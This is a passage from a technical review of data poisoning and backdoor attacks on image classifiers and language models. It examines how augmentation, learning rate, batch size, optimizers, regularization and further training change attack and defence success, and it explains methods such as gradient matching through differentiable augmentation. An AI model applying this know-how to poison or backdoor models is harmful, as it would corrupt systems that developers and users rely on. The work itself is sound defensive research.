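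Success also depends heavily on the target and the intended label, which the average doesn't show. In 59% of the 900 attacks, all eight runs succeeded. If every attack had the same 79% chance in every run, only about 15% would succeed in all eight. In another 17% of attacks, fewer than 40% of the runs succeeded. Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would be harder to attack by training 100 clean networks and recording how often each network classified the image correctly over the course of training. Gradient matching succeeded in 47% of runs on the airplanes that clean networks got right most consistently and in 94% on those they got right least consistently. So a benchmark that draws its targets at random, as the 2021 one did, may understate the danger from an attacker who can choose among several photographs.

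Benchmarks for image backdoors have mostly varied things other than the victim's training settings. *BackdoorBench* (2024) covers five poisoning ratios, four network designs and four datasets. It also examines how sensitive each attack is to its own parameters, not the victim's. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a single protocol with three classical classifiers, such as logistic regression, on simple images.

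A backdoor's success rate can stay almost the same across training settings while the success of defences against it changes. *TARE* (2026) compares two training recipes for the BadNets patch attack on the same architecture. One recipe trains for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, and the other, taken from BackdoorBench, trains for 100 epochs at 0.01. The backdoor worked about 95% of the time with the first and 90% with the second. But with the BackdoorBench recipe, five of six defences removed the backdoor, including one that had never worked on networks from the first recipe. Changing only the learning rate let three defences work, two of them only partly. The exact counts are uncertain because each recipe had only three trained networks, but they suggest that a defence's results on a single recipe may not hold for others.

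For language models, *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same complaint as the one from 2021. It points out that earlier studies of models that summarize code varied the share of poisoned data but fixed everything else, and that one of them didn't report its batch size. When Wang, Yang and colleagues varied the batch size with 0.05% of the data poisoned, a backdoor in the model CodeT5 worked on over 30% of triggered inputs at a batch size of 1 and on none at larger batch sizes.

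*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on attacks that need no trigger. The attacker adds ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make the model include a chosen word, such as the name of a country, in every poem it writes. The success rate, measured as the share of poems that contain the word, averaged 39% over all models and 16 versions of the attack. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version exceeded 70%.

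These averages apply to a particular way of training. Sun and colleagues report a mean success rate of 43.1% for LoRA adapters but 4.7% when the victim fine-tunes all of the model's weights. In a separate comparison, training on the full text of each example instead of only the response cut the rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. These drops are as large as many of those from 2021, and here too the victim might choose the safer option for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Sun and colleagues averaged over three rounds of text generation per trained model, which captures randomness in the model's answers but not in its training.

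The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may partly reflect the learning rate, which practitioners usually set much lower for full fine-tuning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a controlled test of the learning rate for attacks of this kind, using 36 pairs of poisoned models whose learning rates differ by a factor of two. The attack succeeded in 16 of the 36 models with the higher rate and in none with the lower. Results hardly differed between the two seeds, which had eight successes each. But in half of the pairs, one model came from earlier training without a recorded seed, so those pairs may differ in more than the learning rate.

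A higher learning rate sometimes hurts the attacker. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and then merge the results. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that four published backdoor attacks by malicious participants became less successful as the honest participants raised their learning rate. Presumably the honest participants' larger updates outweigh the attacker's, whereas a victim who trains alone at a higher learning rate also takes larger steps on the poisoned examples.

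## Data augmentation

In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, every combination of training settings that reduced the success of the four published attacks included data augmentation. For CIFAR-10, each time the training code loads a 32-by-32 image, it usually adds a blank border four pixels wide, cuts out a random 32-by-32 window and mirrors the result half of the time. The window has nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, so each image has 162 versions.

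### Why a shifted poison may stop working

An attacker who ignores augmentation tunes every pixel of a poison as if the network will train on the image exactly as saved. Under the standard augmentation recipe, this happens about once in 162 uses. Geiping and colleagues trained their victim models for 40 epochs, which gives a poison a 22% chance of appearing unaltered even once. The crop also removes about 13% of the image on average.

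Write $x_i$ for the original image, $\Delta_i$ for the attacker's perturbation and $T$ for the random crop and flip. Since $T$ only moves pixels around or cuts them off, it acts on the two parts of the poison separately:

$$T(x_i + \Delta_i) = T(x_i) + T(\Delta_i)$$

The attacker optimized $\Delta_i$, but the victim learns from the augmented version, $T(\Delta_i)$. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after it is shifted. The perturbation has no such meaning to preserve, and the attacker did not optimize its shifted version to be useful.

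Convolutional networks partly reduce how much augmentation disrupts a poison. They apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a shifted pattern produces roughly the same features in a different place. But most designs skip pixels when they shrink the image between layers, so even a one-pixel shift can change the features. A filter that responds to a pattern may also fail to respond to its mirror image.

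Augmentation should weaken a backdoor patch less than a targeted attack, because the attacker didn't tune the patch to one arrangement of pixels and the same patch appears in hundreds of images with the same label. The network can learn the patch in every position where the crops put it, and mirrored too, so it will probably still recognize it at test time. This reasoning fails if the patch is so near the edge that crops often cut it off. It may also fail for backdoors that need more than the patch. The clean-label backdoor, which collapsed in the benchmark, relies on making the rest of the picture hard to recognize, and augmentation may partly undo that. The hidden-trigger backdoor doesn't put the patch in the training data, so its finely tuned poisons should be about as fragile as those of a targeted attack.

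### Gradient matching with and without augmentation

Geiping and colleagues measured the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16/255. They made poisons for ten randomly drawn targets and trained eight victims on each poisoned dataset. Each success rate below is an average over these targets and victims.

| Surrogates | Attacker optimizes through crops and flips | Victim augments | Success rate | Standard error (points) |
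|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% | 12.3 |
| 8 | no | no (as printed) | 78.75% | 11.8 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% | 6.1 |

When the victim trained with crops and flips, 32.5% of attacks succeeded if the attacker had not planned for them, compared with 91.25% if the attacker had. The gap is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

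Augmentation apparently protected some targets in nearly every run and others hardly at all, though ten targets are too few to be sure. The evidence is the large standard error in the second row, 12.3 points. It would have been about 5 points if all 80 runs had been independent with the same chance of success, and about 15 if the attack had always worked on some targets and never on the others.

The third row is probably a misprint. As printed, eight surrogates did worse than one against victims who don't augment, which would be odd and would contradict the caption's claim that differentiable augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight models. Both problems disappear if the victims in that row did augment. Eight surrogates would then have raised the success rate from 32.5% to 78.75%, and optimizing through crops and flips would have raised it to 91.25% with a single surrogate. The last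 two rates differ by less than one standard error, so the table doesn't show which method is better. But optimizing through augmentation takes much less computation, because the attacker doesn't have to train seven more networks.

### How the attacker plans for crops and flips

The method that produced the last row is called *differentiable data augmentation*. The attacker begins with random perturbations and a trained surrogate whose weights stay fixed, and repeats the following steps 250 times:

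1. Draw a random shift, crop and possible flip for each poison.
2. Resample the result to the original size by *bilinear interpolation*, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of up to four neighbouring old ones.
3. Measure the mismatch between the gradients of the transformed poisons and the target, as in basic gradient matching.
4. Work out how a small change to each pixel of the original poison would reduce this mismatch.
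5. Change the pixels accordingly and trim any change that exceeds the perturbation bound.

The fourth step is possible because, for a given draw, resampling multiplies the image by a matrix $A_T$ of interpolation weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the transformed image, the gradient with respect to the original is $A_T^{\top} g$. Multiplying by $A_T^{\top}$ passes each transformed pixel's gradient back to the original pixels it came from, scaled by their interpolation weights. Without this step, the attacker would know that a shifted poison worked badly but not which of the saved pixels to change.

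Since every step uses a new draw, the attacker is in effect minimizing an average over transformations:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\theta),\ \sum_i \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(T_i(x_i+\Delta_i), y_i;\theta\big)\right)\right]$$

A perturbation that works in only one position scores badly on average across random crops. The attacker needs to know what kind of crops the victim uses, but not which crops the victim's seed will produce.

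When Geiping and colleagues optimized their poisons for 50 steps instead of 250, the success rate fell from 91.25% to 40%. The poisons had met fewer transformations, but they had also been optimized less overall, so the test doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

### Why MetaPoison lost less

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that crops and flips reduced the success of MetaPoison, but not substantially. They made poisoned dog images to target ten bird images without any augmentation, then trained 30 victim models per bird under each of several changed settings. The result surprised them because such large changes to the images could easily have cancelled the poisons' effect.

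The number of surrogates may explain this. MetaPoison used 24 at different stages of training and regularly restarted them from new weights. Poisons that have to work on so many networks may rely on broader patterns, which would still work when the image is shifted. Huang and colleagues varied the number of surrogates and found that success levelled off at around 24. But augmentation was off by default in their experiments, so this seems to be evidence about new weights rather than crops. The only direct evidence on crops is the eight-surrogate row in Geiping and colleagues' table, if it really is a misprint.

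MetaPoison's faint recolouring is another candidate, because it replaces each colour with a slightly different one by the same rule everywhere in the picture. If $f$ is this rule, then

$$T(f(x_i)) = f(T(x_i))$$

apart from the blank border. A cropped and mirrored poison therefore keeps its recolouring intact, unlike its pixel-level changes. Huang and colleagues tested different strengths of recolouring against one bird, but again apparently without augmentation. Neither paper compares poisons with and without the colour change against victims who augment, which would be the obvious test.

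The networks also differed, since Huang and colleagues used a six-layer one by default. Geiping and colleagues reran MetaPoison in their own training setup, with crops and flips, and it succeeded in 35% of runs on a similar six-layer network and 42.5% on ResNet-18, so the smaller network gave the attack no visible advantage. These rates are near or below the bottom of the 40–90% range that Huang and colleagues reported without augmentation, even though the rerun allowed pixel changes twice as large. The rerun seems to have left out the colour change, so the low rates are compatible with the idea that colour matters. They could equally come from the new targets or the other training settings, and there was no rerun without augmentation for comparison.

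### Mixing images as a defence

Victims can also choose augmentations that change the images much more. *Mixup* blends $k$ training images and their labels:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j y_j$$

where the weights $\lambda_j$ add up to one. *Cutout* blacks out a random patch of an image. *CutMix* pastes a random patch of one image onto another and divides the label in proportion to the areas. *MaxUp* makes several augmented versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

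Mixup weakens the perturbation in each blended image but leaves the total per epoch about the same. In an equal blend of four images, a perturbation of 16/255 shrinks to 4/255, but each poison enters about four blends per epoch. Dilution therefore helps only if many weak perturbations do less than a few strong ones. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova et al., 2020) suggests a different mechanism. A targeted attack has to bend the boundary between classes around one image, and mixup leaves less room for such a bend because it trains the network to change its output gradually between examples. The paper's experiments don't separate the two mechanisms.

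They tested these augmentations against gradient matching, with the same network, budget and perturbation bound as the experiment above. Each run used a new target, a new intended label and one newly trained victim. For the "anticipated" column, the attacker knew the augmentation and trained the surrogate with it.

| Victim's augmentation | Success, not anticipated | Success, anticipated | Clean accuracy |
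|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips (baseline) | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The claim of no accuracy tradeoff in the paper's title holds for the milder augmentations. The two augmentations that nearly stopped the unprepared attacker lowered the victim's accuracy by about 5 and 6 points, and Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge the loss from mixing four images. Two-image mixup has the best tradeoff in the table, as it halved the attack's success rate and lowered accuracy by only about half a point.

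Anticipating the augmentation clearly helped the attack against four-image mixup, by about four standard errors. The other differences are small enough to be chance, including the odd result that anticipating CutMix made the attack worse. But averaged over the five stronger augmentations, anticipation raised the success rate from 38% to 58%, which is hard to attribute to chance. The paper reports 20 runs for every figure, but 20 yes-or-no outcomes can't produce its 81.25% for cutout, so some figures must come from a different number of runs.

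Borgnia and colleagues argue that even an attacker who expects CutMix is at a disadvantage, because the attacker can't know in advance where the cut will fall. The same is true of crops, yet averaging over random draws solved that problem almost completely. Their adaptive attacker did less than this, training the surrogate on mixed images but, as far as the description shows, not mixing the poisons while optimizing them. Mixup is a weighted sum, so differentiating through it would be easy, and the "anticipated" column may well understate what a determined attacker could do.

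The ranking changes against ordinary backdoors. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the same work, added a random 4-by-4 patch to the images of one class and averaged the results over 20 runs with different pairs of classes. When 10% of that class carried the patch, the backdoor worked 45.6% of the time without a defence, 23.9% with mixup and 7.0% with CutMix. When the whole class carried it, the rates were 98.3% without a defence, 99.8% with mixup and 14.1% with CutMix.

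Mixup fails completely in the second case because the patch stays faintly visible in every blend that contains the class. CutMix often produces pieces of the class without the patch, so the network has to learn what the class itself looks like. As a result, clean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 94.2%. An attacker who expected CutMix could try repeating the patch across the image so that most pieces would still contain it.

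The 2021 paper also covers older attacks, with 20 trials for each figure:

| Attack | No defence | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% |

The convex polytope attack held up best. Borgnia and colleagues attribute this to its poisons being designed to surround the target together, whereas feature collision makes each poison independently. Mixing also made poisoning less successful on ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs. Gradient matching succeeded there in nine of ten trials without mixup, five of ten with two-image mixup and three of ten with four-image mixup.

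### A guarantee that doesn't depend on secrecy

All of these rates could rise with a better attack. *DP-InstaHide* therefore adds random noise to the mixed images, which gives a guarantee based on *differential privacy*. A random procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes $U$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in U] \le e^{\eta}\, \Pr[M(D') \in U] + \delta$$

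with small $\eta$ and $\delta$. ($\eta$ is usually written as epsilon, but has nothing to do with the perturbation bound.) Borgnia and colleagues prove that blending $k$ images makes $\eta$ at least $k$ times smaller than the same noise would without blending. Their explanation is that blended images lie closer together, so it takes less noise to hide any one of them.

Now let $U$ be the outcomes in which the victim calls the bird a dog. If $\delta$ is zero and the attacker alters $n$ images, applying the inequality $n$ times gives

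$$p_{\text{poisoned}} \le e^{n\eta}\, p_{\text{clean}}$$

This guarantee limits the success probability over seeds for every attack, even if the attacker knows the whole training procedure. The limit weakens very quickly as the number of poisons grows. To keep 500 poisons from raising the probability more than tenfold, $\eta$ would have to be below 0.005, which is extremely strict. For budgets of 1%, the measured success rates are likely to be more useful than the guarantee. The mixup and CutMix results above come from training without added noise, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

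### What an attacker can guess

Crops and flips are standard, so an attacker can prepare for them without knowing anything about the victim. An attacker is less likely to expect four-image mixup, partly because it lowers accuracy. Most of the protection it gives comes from the attacker not knowing that the victim uses it, so a victim who publishes the training code loses much of that protection.

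Correctly guessing the victim's augmentation added 59 percentage points to the attacker's success rate for crops and flips, 50 for four-image mixup and 15 for MaxUp. The first figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because only in that case did the attacker prepare by optimizing the poisons through the transformations. These experiments date from 2020 and 2021. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons in the previous section don't update these figures because they concern other training settings, and language models have no direct counterpart to a crop or a flip.

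An attacker who is unsure which augmentation the victim uses must choose one to prepare for. Suppose the attacker thinks that the victim uses four-image mixup with probability $q$, and otherwise only crops and flips. Poisons prepared for crops and flips then succeed with probability $0.90(1-q) + 0.05q$. Poisons prepared for mixup succeed with probability $r(1-q) + 0.55q$, where $r$ is their success rate against a victim who doesn't use mixup. If $r$ is also 90%, the attacker should always prepare for mixup. If $r$ is 60%, preparing for mixup is better only when $q$ is above about 38%. Borgnia and colleagues tested each adapted attack only against the augmentation it was adapted to, so $r$ is unknown. Geiping and colleagues' table also has no row in which the attacker prepares for crops and flips and the victim uses neither.

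## Optimizer, learning rate, batch size, regularization and training length

Augmentation changes the images a network learns from, while the victim's other training settings change the training steps and how many there are. A short proposition in *Witches' Brew* helps explain why these settings could matter to an attacker.

### When an ordinary training step helps the attacker

The victim takes each step to lower the training loss on the poisoned dataset. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of that loss at step $k$, and $a_k$ for the gradient of the adversarial loss, which is low when the network calls the bird a dog. The *alignment* $\cos\gamma_k$ is the cosine of the angle between these two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if lowering one loss tends to raise the other. Finally, let $M$ be an upper limit on how fast the adversarial gradient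 changes as the weights move. A plain training step with learning rate $\alpha_k$ then satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k) - \alpha_k \cos\gamma_k\, \|a_k\|\,\|g_k\| + \alpha_k^2 M\, \|g_k\|^2$$

The term with $\cos\gamma_k$ is the attacker's gain from the step. The last term allows for overshooting, since the slope of the adversarial loss can change along the way. The gain is larger, and the adversarial loss falls, if

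$$\alpha_k M < \cos\gamma_k\, \frac{\|a_k\|}{\|g_k\|}$$

This is the core of Proposition 1 of Geiping and colleagues, who also multiply the right-hand side by a safety factor below 1. (Their proposition prints the ratio of the two lengths upside down, but their proof has it this way round.)

Suppose the adversarial gradient has length 5, the training gradient has length 0.5, the alignment is only 0.02 and $M$ is 1. The limit on the learning rate is then 0.02 × 5 / 0.5 = 0.2.

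| Learning rate | Gain | Allowance for overshoot | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.000025 | falls by at least 0.000475 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | falls by at least 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | does not rise |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.0225 | may rise by up to 0.0075 |

The guarantee is strongest when the learning rate is half the limit. At a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker would need about five times as many steps for the same guaranteed progress as at 0.1. Above the limit, the loss may still fall, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect a higher learning rate to always help or always hurt an attack. Earlier experiments found both effects. Doubling the learning rate made some failed attacks on language models succeed in *Localize-and-Detect*, while a higher rate among honest participants weakened the backdoors in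 federated learning.

Geiping and colleagues also claim that if the alignment eventually stays above some fixed positive value, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero. This doesn't follow from their assumptions, because the victim may finish training first. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, a training loss of $\theta^2/2$ and an adversarial loss of $\sqrt{1+(\theta+5)^2}$. If training starts at $\theta = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.1, every step moves the weight towards 0 and lowers both losses. But the weight settles at 0, where the training gradient is zero and the adversarial gradient isn't, because the adversarial loss has its minimum at −5. The proof fails here because it treats the learning rate as always close to its upper limit, which in this example grows without bound as the training gradient vanishes. Alignment is therefore not enough, because the poisons also have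 to move the target across the boundary before the victim has fitted its data.

Real victim models aren't trained with plain gradient steps either. Geiping and colleagues trained theirs with batches of 128 images, weight decay and a momentum of 0.9. At that setting, each step carries over nine tenths of the previous one, so a gradient eventually moves the weights about ten times as far as the learning rate alone would.

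Adam can even reverse a step's effect on the adversarial loss, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose a model has two weights, the training gradient is (1, 0.1) and the adversarial gradient is (1, −5). Their dot product is 0.5, so a small plain step lowers the adversarial loss. Adam's first step moves both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1), and the dot product becomes −4. The same poisons now push the target away from the attacker's label. With other numbers Adam would help the attacker, which may be why neither Adam nor SGD was consistently safer in the 2020 benchmark.

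Nobody knows $M$ for a real network, so an attacker can't use the inequality to work out which learning rates are favourable. It is more useful as a description of what an attack needs to succeed.

### Alignment from the first epoch to the last

Gradient matching maximizes the alignment only at the weights of a trained surrogate, but the attack needs it along most of the victim's path.

Geiping and colleagues explain why it might carry over by considering an attacker with no perturbation bound. This attacker could turn a poison into an exact copy of the bird photograph while keeping the label "dog". The poison's gradient would then equal the adversarial gradient for every set of weights. A poison within a tight bound can only approximate the photograph's gradient, and the approximation may be good for some weights and poor for others.

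One experiment tested how well the gradient alignment lasted by training one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. For each epoch, it measured the average cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of each batch. Early in training, this average was positive for both networks. It stayed positive to the end for the poisoned network but turned negative for the clean one, so ordinary training was moving the target away from the attacker's label.

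This fits Huang and colleagues' loss curves, which rose in clean networks and fell in heavily poisoned ones. The poisons therefore have to overcome the clean data's opposing influence, which may help explain why a poisoning budget that is slightly too small can have almost no effect.

The alignment plot is weaker evidence than the proposition requires, because an average over an epoch can be positive even if many of its steps work against the attacker. Many batches contain at most one poisoned example. Geiping and colleagues argue that the sign of the alignment is crucial and its size less so, but under their inequality the size also matters because it determines how high the learning rate can be.

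The evidence is better for matching the gradient's direction and ignoring its length. Gradient lengths change greatly during training, so a poison that matches the length at one stage will be wrong at another. When Geiping and colleagues made the attack match both, by minimizing the squared distance between the gradients, success fell from 91.25% to 61.25% over ten targets with eight victims each. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors. However, the squared distance worked better for versions of the network with less than a quarter of the usual width.

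### New learning rates and batch sizes

Huang and colleagues also varied other settings in their test of crops and flips, which used 30 victims for each of ten target birds. They made the poisons for a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no regularization, then changed each of these settings when training the victims.

Large changes in the learning rate or batch size reduced MetaPoison's success somewhat but not substantially, and Huang and colleagues don't list regularization among the changes that hurt it. With 300 runs per setting, chance in training adds a standard error of at most 3 percentage points to each average for these ten birds, so a collapse as large as the one in the 2020 benchmark would have been obvious. The result is less certain to extend to other targets, because MetaPoison's success varied so much between photographs.

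MetaPoison's use of many surrogate networks may explain this, as it may for crops and flips. The surrogates all trained at the baseline settings, but the poisons were made to work at many points on many training paths. A new learning rate sends the victim along another path through the possible weights. Poisons made against a single network might work less well after such a change, though Huang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

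Changing the batch size, with everything else equal, does not change the poisons' share of the data. It changes how many steps that share is spread over. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, the expected numbers per epoch are:

| Batch size | Steps per epoch | Steps with at least one poison | Poisons in an average batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,563 | about 430 | 0.32 |
| 125 | 400 | about 286 | 1.25 |
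| 500 | 100 | about 99 | 5 |

Larger batches pack the same poisons into fewer steps. Researchers can test whether this matters more easily in a language model, where they can insert poisons at chosen points in a long training run. Souly, Rando and colleagues did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), using Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and added examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisons made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and poisoned batches came every step, every second step or every fifth step.

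For a given number of poisons, the spacing of the poisoned batches had little effect on the share of triggered outputs that switched to German. But when each poisoned batch held more poisons, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behavior. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, however many poisons each step includes. They don't expect this to matter in real attacks, because few batches would contain many poisons.

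If they are right about the steps, larger batches should hurt an attacker who has many poisons. The backdoor in CodeT5, described earlier, worked at a batch size of 1 and failed at larger sizes, probably because each poison has less weight in an averaged gradient and the victim takes fewer steps per epoch. Packing several poisons into one batch can't be the main reason, because at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, a moderately larger batch still rarely holds two.

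### Optimizers, schedules and the victim who tries again

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, tested plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam. They ran each optimizer with three learning-rate schedules: a smooth decay, a tenfold drop at epoch 50, and tenfold drops at epochs 50 and 75.

The paper used availability poisons that altered every image in CIFAR-10. The simplest added the same random noise to all images of a class. Two others added a grid of 4 or 16 coloured blocks, which was also the same for all images of a class. Error-maximizing and error-minimizing poisons add changes chosen to raise or lower a surrogate model's loss, respectively. The paper's own *autoregressive* poisons are made without a surrogate. They start from a few random values and set each pixel's change to a weighted sum of the changes to its neighbours,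 with weights specific to the class.

A ResNet-18 trained on clean images reached 93.6% accuracy in the same paper. The table gives the victim's average accuracy over the nine combinations, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Poison | Average accuracy | Spread (±) | Best accuracy among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 12.2% | 1.2 | at most 16% |
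| Error-maximizing | 16.6% | 2.8 | at most 25% |
| 16 blocks | 18.7% | 5.5 | at most 35% |
| 4 blocks | 22.9% | 7.6 | at most 45% |
| Error-minimizing | 23.0% | 7.2 | at most 44% |
| Random noise | 33.4% | 31.2 | at least 59% |

The paper doesn't define the spread, but it is presumably a standard deviation, since nine accuracies between 0 and 100% can't have a standard error of 31 points. The upper limits follow from the fact that no value in a group of nine can be more than about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. For random noise, that limit would exceed 100%. However, because accuracies can't be negative, a spread that large around an average of 33.4% requires at least one combination to have reached 59%.

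The spread matters more than the average here because the victim can see the damage. Someone whose model reaches 20% accuracy on a clean test set will probably change the optimizer or the schedule, try again, and keep the best model. A victim who tried all nine combinations would have reached at least 59% accuracy against random noise, but at most 16% against autoregressive poisons. A persistent victim can therefore largely escape random noise, even though the average accuracy of 33% makes it look like a moderately strong poison.

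This doesn't apply to targeted attacks. Their victims have no reason to retrain, because accuracy looks normal and they don't know which photograph to check. The attack's average success over plausible settings is therefore more relevant.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do not separately report the spread over seeds for this test, so some of the variation between combinations could be due to chance. This is especially true for random noise, if its success is as close to all-or-nothing as it appears from the numbers.

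### Regularization

Regularization makes a model less free to fit its training data exactly. *Weight decay*, a common form, adds a penalty for large weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

In small models with a convex training loss, this penalty limits what poisons can do. If the attacker alters $n$ of the $N$ examples, the training loss is an average over examples, and no single example's gradient is longer than $G$, then

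$$\|\theta_{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}\| \le \frac{2Gn}{\lambda N}$$

With $G = 1$ and 1% of the data poisoned, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps the weights within 0.2 of their values under clean training. Geiping and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0005 in their experiments, for which the limit is 40. That would allow almost any change. The formula also doesn't apply to deep networks, because their loss isn't convex. Raising $\lambda$ tightens the limit but also keeps the victim from fitting the clean data.

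Victims usually tune the regularization strength $\lambda$, and the poisons can affect which value they choose. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and Spencer (2023) accounted for this effect in an attack on several kinds of classifier. They found that studies which hold such settings constant underestimate both the models' robustness and the benefit of regularization. Fixing the value in advance could also harm a model's performance.

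Their attacks aim to lower accuracy, which can affect how the victim tunes regularization. If poisoned data makes a weakly regularized model perform badly on trustworthy validation images, the victim will tend to choose a stronger penalty. With a targeted attack that changes one prediction and leaves accuracy alone, the victim would probably choose the same penalty as for clean data.

The results for backdoors are less consistent. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong et al., 2020) found that regularization usually, but not always, lowers a backdoor's success rate. A later comparison of image backdoors, *SoK* (2023), criticizes earlier work for testing regularization only in a specific setting. There is also no strong reason to expect a penalty on complexity to remove a backdoor, because a coloured patch in the corner is a simpler feature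 than the shape of a dog, and a network may not need large weights to detect it.

Victims can also limit the influence of individual examples by shortening long gradients and adding random noise to them, a method borrowed from differential privacy. In the inequality for a single training step, noise that averages to zero doesn't change the attacker's expected gain, but it increases the overshoot. Geiping and colleagues tested this defense against gradient matching with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Reducing the attack's success below 15% lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 20 points. An attacker who knew the noise level could also counter the defense effectively by shortening and perturbing the gradients in the same way while making the poisons.

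### When a network learns the poison

A poison has little effect in any one training step. While making poisons for 10% of the training data, Huang and colleagues tracked the adversarial loss two training steps after the poisons entered a surrogate's training. Optimizing the poisons lowered this loss from about 9 to about 4, but never below zero, where the target changes class. Victims trained on the finished poisons did misclassify the target, so the small effects added up over many steps.

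For availability poisons, the speed of learning seems to matter a great deal. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite their earlier paper, *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), in which the poisons that networks learned soonest did the most harm. A plausible explanation is that once a network can tell the classes apart by the added pattern, too little training loss is left to make it learn what dogs and birds look like. If it learns to recognize the animals first, too little loss is left to make it learn the pattern. In the one-weight example, too, the attacker has to make progress before the victim's gradient vanishes.

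Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed the autoregressive poisons to be easy to learn. Because each pixel's change is a fixed weighted sum of its neighbours' changes, a filter with matching weights gives exactly zero wherever the pattern is present. They set the filters of a three-layer network by hand, one for each of ten patterns, and it classified all 50,000 perturbations correctly without any training. This may be why the choice of optimizer hardly mattered, since any reasonable optimizer should find such an easy shortcut early in training.

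This evidence comes from attacks that poison every image. When 1% of the images are poisoned, a model that learns those images quickly must still learn the other 99%, so the speed of learning the poisons may matter less for targeted attacks.

### Does longer training strengthen the poison or erase it?

The effect of longer training depends on whether the additional steps use poisoned or clean data. Huang and colleagues trained on the same poisoned dataset for 200 epochs, although their networks had fitted the training images after about 50. The adversarial loss levelled off, so the extra epochs neither stopped the strong attack at a 5% budget from working nor made the borderline attack at 0.5% clearly succeed or fail.

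This stability is expected once the training gradient has become small. The learning rate also dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, which would have slowed any later change.

Xu and colleagues' victims trained for 40 epochs and the benchmark's for 200, but the targets also differed, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of training length. A controlled test would train victims on the same poisoned files for different numbers of epochs and fit the learning-rate schedule to each length. Otherwise the longer runs would also spend more time at high or low learning rates.

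Further training on clean data weakens backdoors, as Truong and colleagues found in image classifiers and Souly and colleagues found in the language-switching model. Once the trigger worked almost every time in every version of that model, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had inserted the poisons.

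Souly and colleagues compared only three ways of mixing in the poisons, and one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They therefore draw no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest. A success rate measured right after poisoning is a poor guide to how well the backdoor will survive, which matters for language models because developers often train them further on other data.

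Clean data may erase a backdoor only slowly because it rarely contains the trigger. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) calls two sets of examples incompatible if training on one does not improve performance on the other. Its results for three image backdoors suggest that poisoned and clean images are incompatible. If so, training on clean images does nothing to maintain the backdoor but doesn't directly contradict it either, so the backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

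Jin and colleagues use the same property to find poisons before the final training. They repeatedly train on part of the dataset and keep the examples that the resulting model fits best. This separates the data into groups, where training on one group improves the model's fit to that group only. Models trained on each group then vote on which groups are clean. This reduced backdoor success to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios, so it may be more reliable than counting on later training to remove the poison's effect.

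### Does early stopping protect the victim?

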